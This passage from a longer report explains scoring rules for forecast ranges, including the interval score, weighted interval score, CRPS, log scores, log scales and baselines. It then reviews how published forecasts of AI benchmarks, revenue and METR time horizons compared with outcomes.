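| 10 to 24 | 14 | 10 × 6.4 = 64 | 78 |
| 8 to 40 | 32 | 0 | 32 |

The wider range wins easily, but the narrower one would have won for any revenue between $8.2 billion and $25.8 billion, including some outcomes just outside its own limits. At $25 billion, for example, it would have scored 14 + 10 = 24. A range that narrowly misses can therefore still get the better interval score, whereas coverage counts a miss of $1 billion the same as a miss of $100 billion.

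The interval score also ignores where the outcome falls inside the range. Asking for several ranges and a median gives a fuller picture, which the weighted interval score combines into one number. With median $m$ and $K$ ranges, it is

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explained this score for Covid-19 forecasts, which came as a median and eleven ranges. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the score the de facto standard in disease forecasting.

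The score also works with a single range. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) asked about the same revenue figure, and an early forecast combining seven people's answers had a median of $15.7 billion and a 50% range of 8.7 to 29.8. The outcome was just above the range, so the interval score is 21.1 + 4 × 0.6, or about 23.5, and the weighted interval score is

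$$\frac{\frac12 \times 14.7 + \frac14 \times 23.5}{1.5} \approx 8.8.$$

About 3.5 of this score comes from the width of the range and 5.3 from forecasting too low. Someone who gave the single number 15.7 with complete confidence would have scored 14.7, the size of the error.

As the number of evenly spaced ranges grows, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

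$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is $x$ or less, and the second term is 1 if the outcome was $x$ or less and 0 if not. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It has the same unit as the forecast quantity, in this case billions of dollars.

The logarithmic score is $-\ln f(y)$, where $f(y)$ is the density the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it depends on only one point of the distribution. A forecaster who stated only a range can't receive a log score until they or the scorer supplies a full density.

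### Near misses and extreme surprises

To compare the scores, suppose that each invented range is the central 80% of a bell curve in the logarithm of revenue. These are the scores on the log scale for the actual outcome, for $25 billion, and for an extreme surprise of $100 billion:

| Outcome | Range | Interval score | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 10 to 24 | 1.3 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
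| | 8 to 40 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| $30.4 billion | 10 to 24 | 3.2 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| | 8 to 40 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| $100 billion | 10 to 24 | 15.1 | 1.67 | 14.7 |
| | 8 to 40 | 10.8 | 1.37 | 4.2 |

At $25 billion the narrower forecast does better on the interval score, while the wider one, whose median is closer to the outcome, does better on the other two. At $100 billion all three scores rank the forecasts in the same order, but the gaps differ in size. Far from the forecast, the interval score and the CRPS grow in proportion to the miss, while the log score of a bell curve grows with the square of the miss. The gap of 10.5 between the two log scores means the wider forecast gave the outcome about 38,000 times as much probability density as the narrower one.

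Different scores can also rank the same forecasts differently after a surprise. Bracher and colleagues compared two forecasts of a case count, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. When the count is 190, the first has the better log score because its tail is heavier. The second has the better weighted interval score (88 against 104, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to the outcome. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first, so the second was arguably more useful even though it gave the outcome a lower probability.

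The log score is infinite if a forecaster gave the actual outcome zero probability. An American influenza forecasting contest capped the penalty to avoid this, but the capped score was no longer proper. Metaculus instead adds a small constant to every density. It also treats outcomes beyond a question's limits as yes-or-no events. The early revenue forecast put a single 15% probability on more than $40 billion, so its log score would have been the same at $41 billion as at $100 billion.

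*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that the CRPS can be quite lenient towards extreme misses. The choice of score mattered when Metaculus compared two ways of combining its users' forecasts on AI questions: a plain median and a more elaborate method that made the forecasts more extreme. Their CRPS values were close, at 0.096 and 0.103, but the plain median did better on the log score, which penalises overconfidence more heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

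For most AI forecasts, the weighted interval score seems the better choice. The figure of 38,000 came almost entirely from assuming a bell curve, which neither invented forecaster had stated. Members of the LEAP panel likewise usually give only three quantiles, so a log score after a big surprise would mostly reflect the curve that the researchers fitted. The log score makes more sense for forecasters who specify their own tails and for readers for whom one confident mistake would be very harmful.

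### Dollars or logarithms

With the ranges and the outcome in natural logarithms, the interval scores for the actual revenue are

$$\ln\frac{24}{10} + 10\,\ln\frac{30.4}{24} \approx 3.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{40}{8} \approx 1.6.$$

The wider range still scores better, but a change of scale can sometimes reverse the ranking. If revenue had been $9 billion, the narrower range would have scored better in dollars (24 against 32) but worse in logs (1.9 against 1.6). *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that a change of scale can also reverse a ranking by CRPS. The difference between two log scores, however, stays the same. For the actual revenue, the log scores are 5.2 and 4.2 in dollars, and 1.8 and 0.8 in logs.

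When a quantity grows exponentially, the scale used for scoring determines which errors count most. Suppose the best time horizon turns out to be 160 hours. A forecaster who expected one doubling too few said 80 hours and is off by 80. Another who expected one doubling too many said 320 hours and is off by 160. They misjudged growth equally, and a score based on the logarithm of hours penalises them equally, but a score in hours penalises the second forecaster twice as much.

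*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for epidemics, which also grow exponentially. If one forecaster overestimates the average growth rate by $\epsilon$ over a period $t$ and another underestimates it by the same amount, the low forecast's error is $e^{-\epsilon t}$ times the high forecast's. On the log scale, each error is $\epsilon t$. A score in logs therefore measures how well people forecast growth, and for small errors it is close to a percentage error.

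The scale matters even more when someone averages scores over several years. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. A forecast 20% too low would miss the first figure by $6 billion and the second by $21 billion. The second error would count three and a half times as much in dollars, but both errors are 0.22 in natural logs.

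Bosse and colleagues tested how scoring in logs affects the results for seven models that forecast Covid-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. On the ordinary scale, the largest penalties came from predicting further increases when an epidemic had already peaked. Scoring in logs gave relatively larger penalties for missing the start of a new wave while numbers were low. The models' ranking mostly stayed the same for a single forecast but changed noticeably when scores were averaged over many forecasts. An AI ability that starts to improve quickly from a low level resembles the start of a wave. A forecaster who misses it would receive only a small penalty if the score is calculated in hours or dollars rather than in their logs.

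Bracher and colleagues defend scoring epidemic forecasts on the ordinary scale, because the largest outbreaks matter most to public health. Similarly, someone planning power stations for data centres needs to know the error in megawatts. The log scale is a better default for time horizons and revenue, but publishing both scores takes little extra work.

The person scoring should choose the scale before seeing the outcome, and convert both the forecast and the outcome to it before calculating the score. Taking the log of the score afterwards makes it improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the true spread was 1, the log of the CRPS was best on average for a forecaster who claimed a spread of 0.9, so scoring this way would have rewarded overconfidence.

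### Events that have not happened yet

A forecast of a date may need to be scored before the event has happened. Leaving out such forecasts would bias the record, because people who predicted early dates would get credit when they were right but no penalty while they were wrong.

A simple solution is to ask, at the end of each year, whether the event has happened yet. Suppose two people forecast when AI will reach some milestone:

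| Chance of reaching it by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 30% | 50% |

If AI hasn't reached the milestone by the end of 2028, the first forecaster's Brier scores add up to $0.4^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.65$ and the second's to $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$. If AI reaches it during 2028, the totals are $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$ and $0.1^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.50$. The probabilities for 2029 don't count yet in either case.

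Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give the general method, which medical researchers need when a study ends before every patient has had the event. They keep the forecast as it is up to the cut-off date $c$ and merge everything later into one outcome, "not yet". For an event that hasn't happened, the two main scores become

$$\text{CRPS}_c = \int_0^c F(s)^2\,ds \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{log score}_c = -\ln\big(1 - F(c)\big).$$

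The first score is the yearly calculation with infinitely small time steps. The forecasters would score 1.20 and 0.36 on the second if AI hadn't reached the milestone by the end of 2028. Neither score measures beliefs about dates after the cut-off, so two forecasters who agree up to that point get the same score, even if one expects the event a year later and the other expects it never to happen.

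The cut-off must not depend on the forecasts or carry information about when the event will happen. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can resolve early only as "yes". If scoring stopped then, forecasters could gain by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts near the deadline. Metaculus therefore still counts the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date, but scores it as zero. AI researchers could break the rule by accident. A study that stopped scoring time horizons once they passed METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement would lose data just when progress was fast.

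The forecasts should also include enough quantiles to read off the probability at the cut-off. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers to a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave the years by which 32 milestones had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore checked the forecasts for the first five and a half years and rounded each probability down to 10%, 50% or 90%. A milestone with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten therefore counted as 10%, although a straight line between the two points gives 24%. Levermore acknowledges that this unfairly penalised the experts.

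### Comparing with a baseline

The experts' average Brier score was 0.21, and how good that is depends on the baseline. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. But Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, so giving every milestone a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, almost as good as the experts' score, though nobody could have known that percentage in advance.

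A skill score makes the comparison explicit:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{average score of the forecaster}}{\text{average score of the baseline}}.$$

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. Strictly speaking, the division makes a proper score improper, but Bosse and colleagues describe the practice as established and largely unproblematic.

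On Metaculus's AI questions with numerical answers, the median forecast had a CRPS of 0.096. A flat distribution over each question's range scored 0.172, so the skill was $1 - 0.096/0.172$, or 44%. The flat distribution is a weak baseline because few informed people would consider all values in the range equally likely, and a question writer can make it weaker by widening the range.

An extrapolation with error bands is more demanding. For the revenue question, forecasters saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, mostly from August 2024. One simple rule assumes that revenue triples every year, which gives $20.3 billion by the end of 2025, with an 80% range from half to double that. Another does the same with revenue doubling every year. Both growth rates were reasonable at the time. Here is how the invented forecasts compare with each rule, using the interval score in logs:

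| Baseline | Its 80% range | Its score | Skill of 10 to 24 | Skill of 8 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue doubles yearly | 5.9 to 23.7 | 3.9 | 17% | 59% |
| Revenue triples yearly | 10.2 to 40.7 | 1.4 | −134% | −16% |

Both forecasters beat the first baseline, but neither beats the second. Someone who picks the baseline after seeing the outcome can therefore reach almost any verdict. The rule for the baseline, including the width of its bands, has to be public before the outcome is known, and the skill score should cover many questions. A good way to set the width is to test the rule on older data, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs.

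A baseline also helps to separate a bad forecaster from a difficult period. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) compared the Bank of England's central inflation forecasts with a simple rule that inflation will stay at its current level. The Bank's average error four quarters ahead almost tripled, from 0.87 percentage points in 2014–2018 to 2.39 in 2019–2023. But the rule's error also rose, from 1.32 to 3.09, so the Bank's skill, the percentage by which its error was smaller than the rule's, fell only from 34% to 23%.

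Simple methods sometimes beat sophisticated ones. In *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools*, Manokhin (2026) compared a neural network with a method that only resamples past values and past errors. The simple method scored better on CRPS overall, and its 95% ranges covered 89% of outcomes, compared with 66% for the neural network.

### The histogram test

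A score combines calibration and sharpness in one number, so it doesn't show what kind of mistake a forecaster tends to make. A histogram of where the outcomes fell in the forecasts can show this. Each outcome's position is $F(y)$, the probability that the forecaster gave to a value no higher than the actual outcome. Under the same bell curves as before, the revenue of $30.4 billion was at the 98% quantile of the narrower forecast and the 80% quantile of the wider one.

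If a forecaster is calibrated, these numbers should be evenly spread between 0 and 1. About a tenth should fall below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so a histogram with ten bars should be roughly flat. The distributions are too narrow if too many outcomes land in the outer bars, and too wide if too many land in the middle. If the bars rise to the right, outcomes tend to be higher than the forecaster expects.

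As Manokhin notes, this is a stricter test than checking coverage at one level. Suppose 40 out of 50 outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 80% ranges and the other ten all fall above them. Coverage is exactly 80%, as it should be, but the histogram has no outcomes in the lowest bar and ten in the highest, while a calibrated forecaster would expect about five in each. Chance alone makes the bars uneven when there are few outcomes.

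The test doesn't require a full distribution. If forecasters give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, about a quarter of the outcomes should fall into each of the four ranges those quantiles create. The test also removes the units, so one histogram can include revenue, time horizons and benchmark scores. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) uses the same conversion to test experts' accuracy across quantities measured on different scales.

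A histogram can be flat even when the forecasts contain opposite mistakes that cancel out, such as revenue forecasts that are too low and benchmark score forecasts that are too high. Separate histograms for each kind of question would reveal these mistakes, but each would contain fewer outcomes. The test also doesn't measure sharpness, so it can only supplement a proper score.

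## How ranges for AI progress have turned out

Since 2021, several groups have published forecasts of AI progress specific enough to compare with what happened. Few published full distributions. Sometimes only the medians are public, so readers can't check whether the ranges around them were wide enough.

### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI model would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks became well known: MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. These were the results for the first two years:

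| Benchmark and date | Best score when people forecast | Hypermind forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 49.8% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

Both outcomes in 2022 were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasts for the other two benchmarks missed by less. Scores for recognising actions in videos were slightly above the forecast, and scores for resisting images altered to fool a model were about four points below it.

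The MATH record came from Minerva, a model Google announced on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If Google had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The forecasters were unlucky with the date, but a jump like this was possible all year, and they gave it almost no chance in their ranges.

Hypermind's software was partly to blame. One participant recalled, in a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), that it had capped the width of the distributions. But the cap can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for a MATH forecast with no cap, and Minerva's score reached about the 75% quantile of their forecast for 2026 four years early.

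For the second round, Steinhardt also made personal forecasts and explained them in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The reasoning is a good example of how to make a range wide enough. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and at that pace they would reach 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, and at 60% of the old pace MATH scores would reach 71% by the same date.

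Progress might also stop for a year. Language models that set broad new records had appeared about 1.7 times a year, so if they arrive at random, the chance of none in a year is $e^{-1.7}$, or 18%. The same calculation for research aimed at mathematics gave 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress higher, at 12%, because he thought the two were probably related and that developers might not test a new model on MATH.

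The outcomes fell at the 41% quantile of Steinhardt's distribution for MATH and the 66% quantile for MMLU. Metaculus users did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt or the Metaculus users, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Two outcomes near the middle of a distribution are a good sign, although ranges that were much too wide would often give the same result.

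The contest's forecast for 2025 was even further off than the one for 2022. In 2021, the median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. Forecasters raised their expectations after Minerva's results, and by July 2022 the median on Metaculus was 88%. That was still a little low, since the best models in 2025 scored over 97% on a 500-problem subset of the test.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

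In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast risks and new technologies, and tried to persuade one another when they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

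| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the first three rows give the chance of a score at least that high, both groups' medians were too low on all three benchmarks. The experts' 80% ranges would still have been wide enough to contain all three outcomes, since the experts gave each more than a 10% chance, but the superforecasters' ranges would have contained only the one for QuALITY. These outcomes are closely related because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so anyone who expected those improvements to come slowly would have done badly on every row.

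The superforecasters' first answers were even lower. Steinhardt reported that their initial 95% quantile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. He thought they had missed the news about Minerva, which had almost reached that score in 2022. The experts may have done better at that stage only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites Steinhardt's work as evidence that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence for improvement is weaker than the review suggests. Steinhardt based his impression of the first-year experts on informal conversations, while the second-year experts made formal forecasts in a tournament. Those forecasts were for 2024, so in 2023 Steinhardt could compare them only with newer Metaculus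 forecasts. The better performance could reflect different people or more effort rather than learning.

The experts' advantage on AI also did not extend to the whole tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects including nuclear weapons and renewable energy as well as AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

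Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Faith in their own field therefore seems as good an explanation for the experts' accuracy about AI as superior insight.

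Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change would have worked poorly for MATH scores.

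### Carlini's quiz

Disagreement among forecasters can show that many ranges are too narrow before the outcome is known. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked visitors to his personal website for forecasts on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For one question, respondents gave a 90% range for the share of other participants an AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini (2025) found that the ranges disagreed so much that at most half of them could contain the outcome.

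The reasoning applies to any set of ranges for the same quantity. Suppose six people answer 60% to 80% and four answer 90% to 99%. No number lies in both ranges, so at most six of the ten people can be right. In general, if person $i$ gives a range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, then whatever the outcome,

$$\text{coverage} \;\le\; \max_x \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le x \le u_i\}.$$

The right-hand side is the largest share of the ranges that any single value can fall inside. If people give 90% ranges and this share is 50%, coverage will be at least 40 percentage points too low. Passing the test doesn't show that the ranges are good, because ten people who agree on the same wrong range would pass.

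Respondents may have disagreed partly because the question was ambiguous and they had different contests in mind. But a 90% range should allow for that ambiguity too, and anyone could have answered 0% to 100%. Some people set upper limits below 50%, even though Carlini thought that OpenAI's o1 model would probably already have beaten half the participants in some contest when the quiz opened.

Carlini saw overconfidence on all the questions. A few people gave a 90% range of $300 billion to $500 billion for what the most valuable AI company would be worth. Another person gave $2 billion to $20 trillion, which is more likely to contain the answer but not very informative. For the cost of training a model, people who thought it could reach tens of billions of dollars tended to give wider ranges than people who were sure it would stay below $1 billion.

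### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Much better evidence on width comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. They were not a typical group. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and most had learned of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Respondents could add an 80% range to each numerical forecast, and Epoch AI published the share of ranges that contained the outcome:

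| Question | Known when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
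| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The outcome fell within 702 of the 906 ranges, or 77%, which is close to the intended 80% and far better than you would expect from Carlini's quiz. The share was 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern together.

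The survey may have helped by asking about the coming year, not 2027 or 2030, and by supplying recent values for each question. Ranges were also optional. Only about a third of the people who answered a question gave a valid one, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The percentages also don't show how narrow the ranges were. Finally, the 906 ranges were for only seven outcomes, so one surprise could change the total considerably.

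Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the coverage for that question may still be based on the lower score.

The medians alone would have given a different impression. The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best known score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the answers given before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those given afterwards was about 10% above it. Together they produced an excellent median from two groups that had missed in opposite directions. (The 24% came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, measured at most 18.7% for the same model.)

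On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents reasoned that companies would be reluctant to report a high score because it would look dangerous and attract scrutiny. Others wrote about how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating from past scores.

The median forecast for revenue was about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given $13 billion to $19 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so most of the error came from underestimating the growth rate.

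Forecasters made a larger proportional error about public concern, in the opposite direction. They expected the share of Americans who considered technology the country's main problem to reach 2%, more than three times the actual 0.625%. Both questions were about how society would respond to AI, and forecasters could not have worked out which way to adjust their answers from optimism about AI progress.

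The survey also asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

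Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Some of the boldest forecasters overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that one member's worst forecast overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and two others' worst forecasts overestimated progress on RE-Bench.

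### Forecasts of time horizons for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, forecast METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, giving a median of 24 hours and a 60% range of roughly 15 to 40. The longest measured horizon in January was about five hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

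Cotra's original range was narrow for a different reason. It was no wider than measurement error alone would require, so it left no room for doubt about AI progress itself. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings. With measurement error of that size, the 60% range for the published December estimate would have to be 14 to 41 hours, even if the true horizon were known to be exactly 24 hours.

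In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra still considered the January forecast clearly too conservative by mid-2026. This is hard to confirm because almost all of the January range lies above 16 hours, where METR warns that measurements with its current tasks are unreliable.

In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

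A record can't fall, so at least half of the public's central forecasts were already too low. The experts' median was still 18 minutes above the record. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the rate implied by the experts' forecast, the record would have passed that median after about another month. The question remains open until the end of December, and METR's estimates rise in jumps as it tests new models.

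The Forecasting Research Institute's summary reports only medians for this question, so readers can't tell whether the May measurement surprised the panel. An expert with a median of 3.4 hours might have had an 80% range of 2 to 8 hours, which would make the measured 3.1 hours unremarkable. If the range was instead 3 to 4 hours, nearly all the progress the expert expected that year had happened by May.

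The experts forecast growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December. Growth at that rate would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. Either they expected growth to slow sharply after 2026 or their two forecasts were inconsistent. The superforecasters' median date of 2028 was much closer to the date implied by their own growth forecast. The public's median date was 2037.

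### Direction and width

If outcomes keep landing above a forecaster's median, the forecasts are too low and the centre of the range should move up. A range is too narrow if outcomes fall outside it too often, on either side. Two questions in the AI Digest survey show the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was seven points too high, but 87% of the 80% ranges still contained the outcome. On FrontierMath, the median was less than a point off, but only 76.5% of the ranges contained the outcome. Comparing only medians with outcomes would have made the FrontierMath forecasts look better.

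Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Overall, the outcomes were spread across the forecast distributions about as evenly as they should be, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Metaculus users had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could have been chance.

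Some of those other measures have little to do with AI capability. As Prieto points out, the computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The results still show that a forecaster can't correct every AI forecast by moving it upwards, but they don't show that AI progress as a whole was slower than expected.

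Prieto also found that Metaculus users' ranges were too narrow at the bottom, even though the best-known failures of AI forecasting, such as MATH in 2022, were at the top. When an outcome was below the users' median, it was more likely to be below their 10% quantile than between the two. In calibrated forecasts, only one in five of the outcomes below the median should be that low.

Moving every forecast upwards after Steinhardt's first round would have improved the Cybench and revenue forecasts in 2025 but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified. Its median was 88%, already slightly above the 87% of problems solved by at least one of the many models Epoch AI had tested.

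## Why calibration is hard to establish for AI forecasts

The AI forecasts scored so far cover only a few outcomes, many of which moved together. Central banks have forecast the same quantities every quarter for decades, so they should find it much easier to show that their ranges are calibrated. The Bank of England's early fan charts suggest that even a central bank needs many years to do so.

### The Bank of England's early record

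In 2005, four economists at the Bank compared its fan charts with the outcomes. In the Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, they report how many outcomes fell inside the central 50% bands (the MPC is the Monetary Policy Committee):

| Forecast | Outcomes | Inside the central 50% bands |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 15 (63%) |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 18 (82%) |
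| Growth, one year ahead | 25 | 13 (52%) |
| Growth, two years ahead | 21 | 15 (71%) |

The result for inflation two years ahead is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks, because successive forecasts overlap and so share many of the same shocks. If the 22 forecasts were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get 18 or more outcomes inside the bands only about once in 460 attempts. But just over seven years passed between the first forecast and the last outcome, which leaves room for only three two-year periods that don't overlap. A calibrated forecaster would get three hits out of three one time in eight. The Bank's economists said the sample was too small for strong conclusions.

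Outside economists were more critical. Wallis found that 15 of 22 outcomes fell inside the central 50% bands one year ahead. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points, while the Bank had allowed for between 0.48 and 0.79. *Evaluating the Bank of England density forecasts of inflation* (Clements, 2004) tested the same series. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* (Galbraith and van Norden, 2009) summarizes the two studies as finding that forecasts for the current and next quarter fitted well, but year-ahead forecasts gave too much probability to high inflation.

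Wallis's conclusion that the Bank overstated its uncertainty seems right for those years, but the count of 15 out of 22 is weak support for it. The Bank's forecasts overlapped, and even if they had been independent, luck would produce a count that high about 7% of the time. The National Institute's yearly forecasts, though fewer, are better evidence because they barely overlapped. All seven outcomes in Wallis's data fell inside the central 50% range, which would happen by luck once in 128 times.

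### What ten or twenty outcomes can show

Suppose someone gives 90% ranges for ten unrelated quantities. This is how many outcomes would fall inside if the ranges are calibrated, and if they really contain the outcome only 70% of the time:

| Hits out of ten | Calibrated 90% ranges | Ranges with 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 9 | 39% | 12% |
| 8 | 19% | 23% |
| 7 or fewer | 7% | 62% |

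Ten forecasts are too few to reliably tell a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. If both give 90% ranges for ten independent outcomes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster still has a 7% chance of seven or fewer hits. A forecaster whose ranges contain the outcome only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of eight or more, which most people would consider a respectable result. Smaller faults take far more data to detect. A scorer needs about 70 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that a forecaster's 90% ranges have only 80% coverage, with a 5% chance of wrongly judging a calibrated forecaster overconfident.

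Questions about AI in the same year are not independent, because they share a common cause, the pace of progress. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors on any two questions, the average error over $n$ questions is as uncertain as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, twenty questions carry the information of $20/(1 + 19 \times 0.5)$, or about two. Adding questions hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. Even a thousand questions would still be worth about two. The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, since measuring the real correlation would itself take many years of outcomes.

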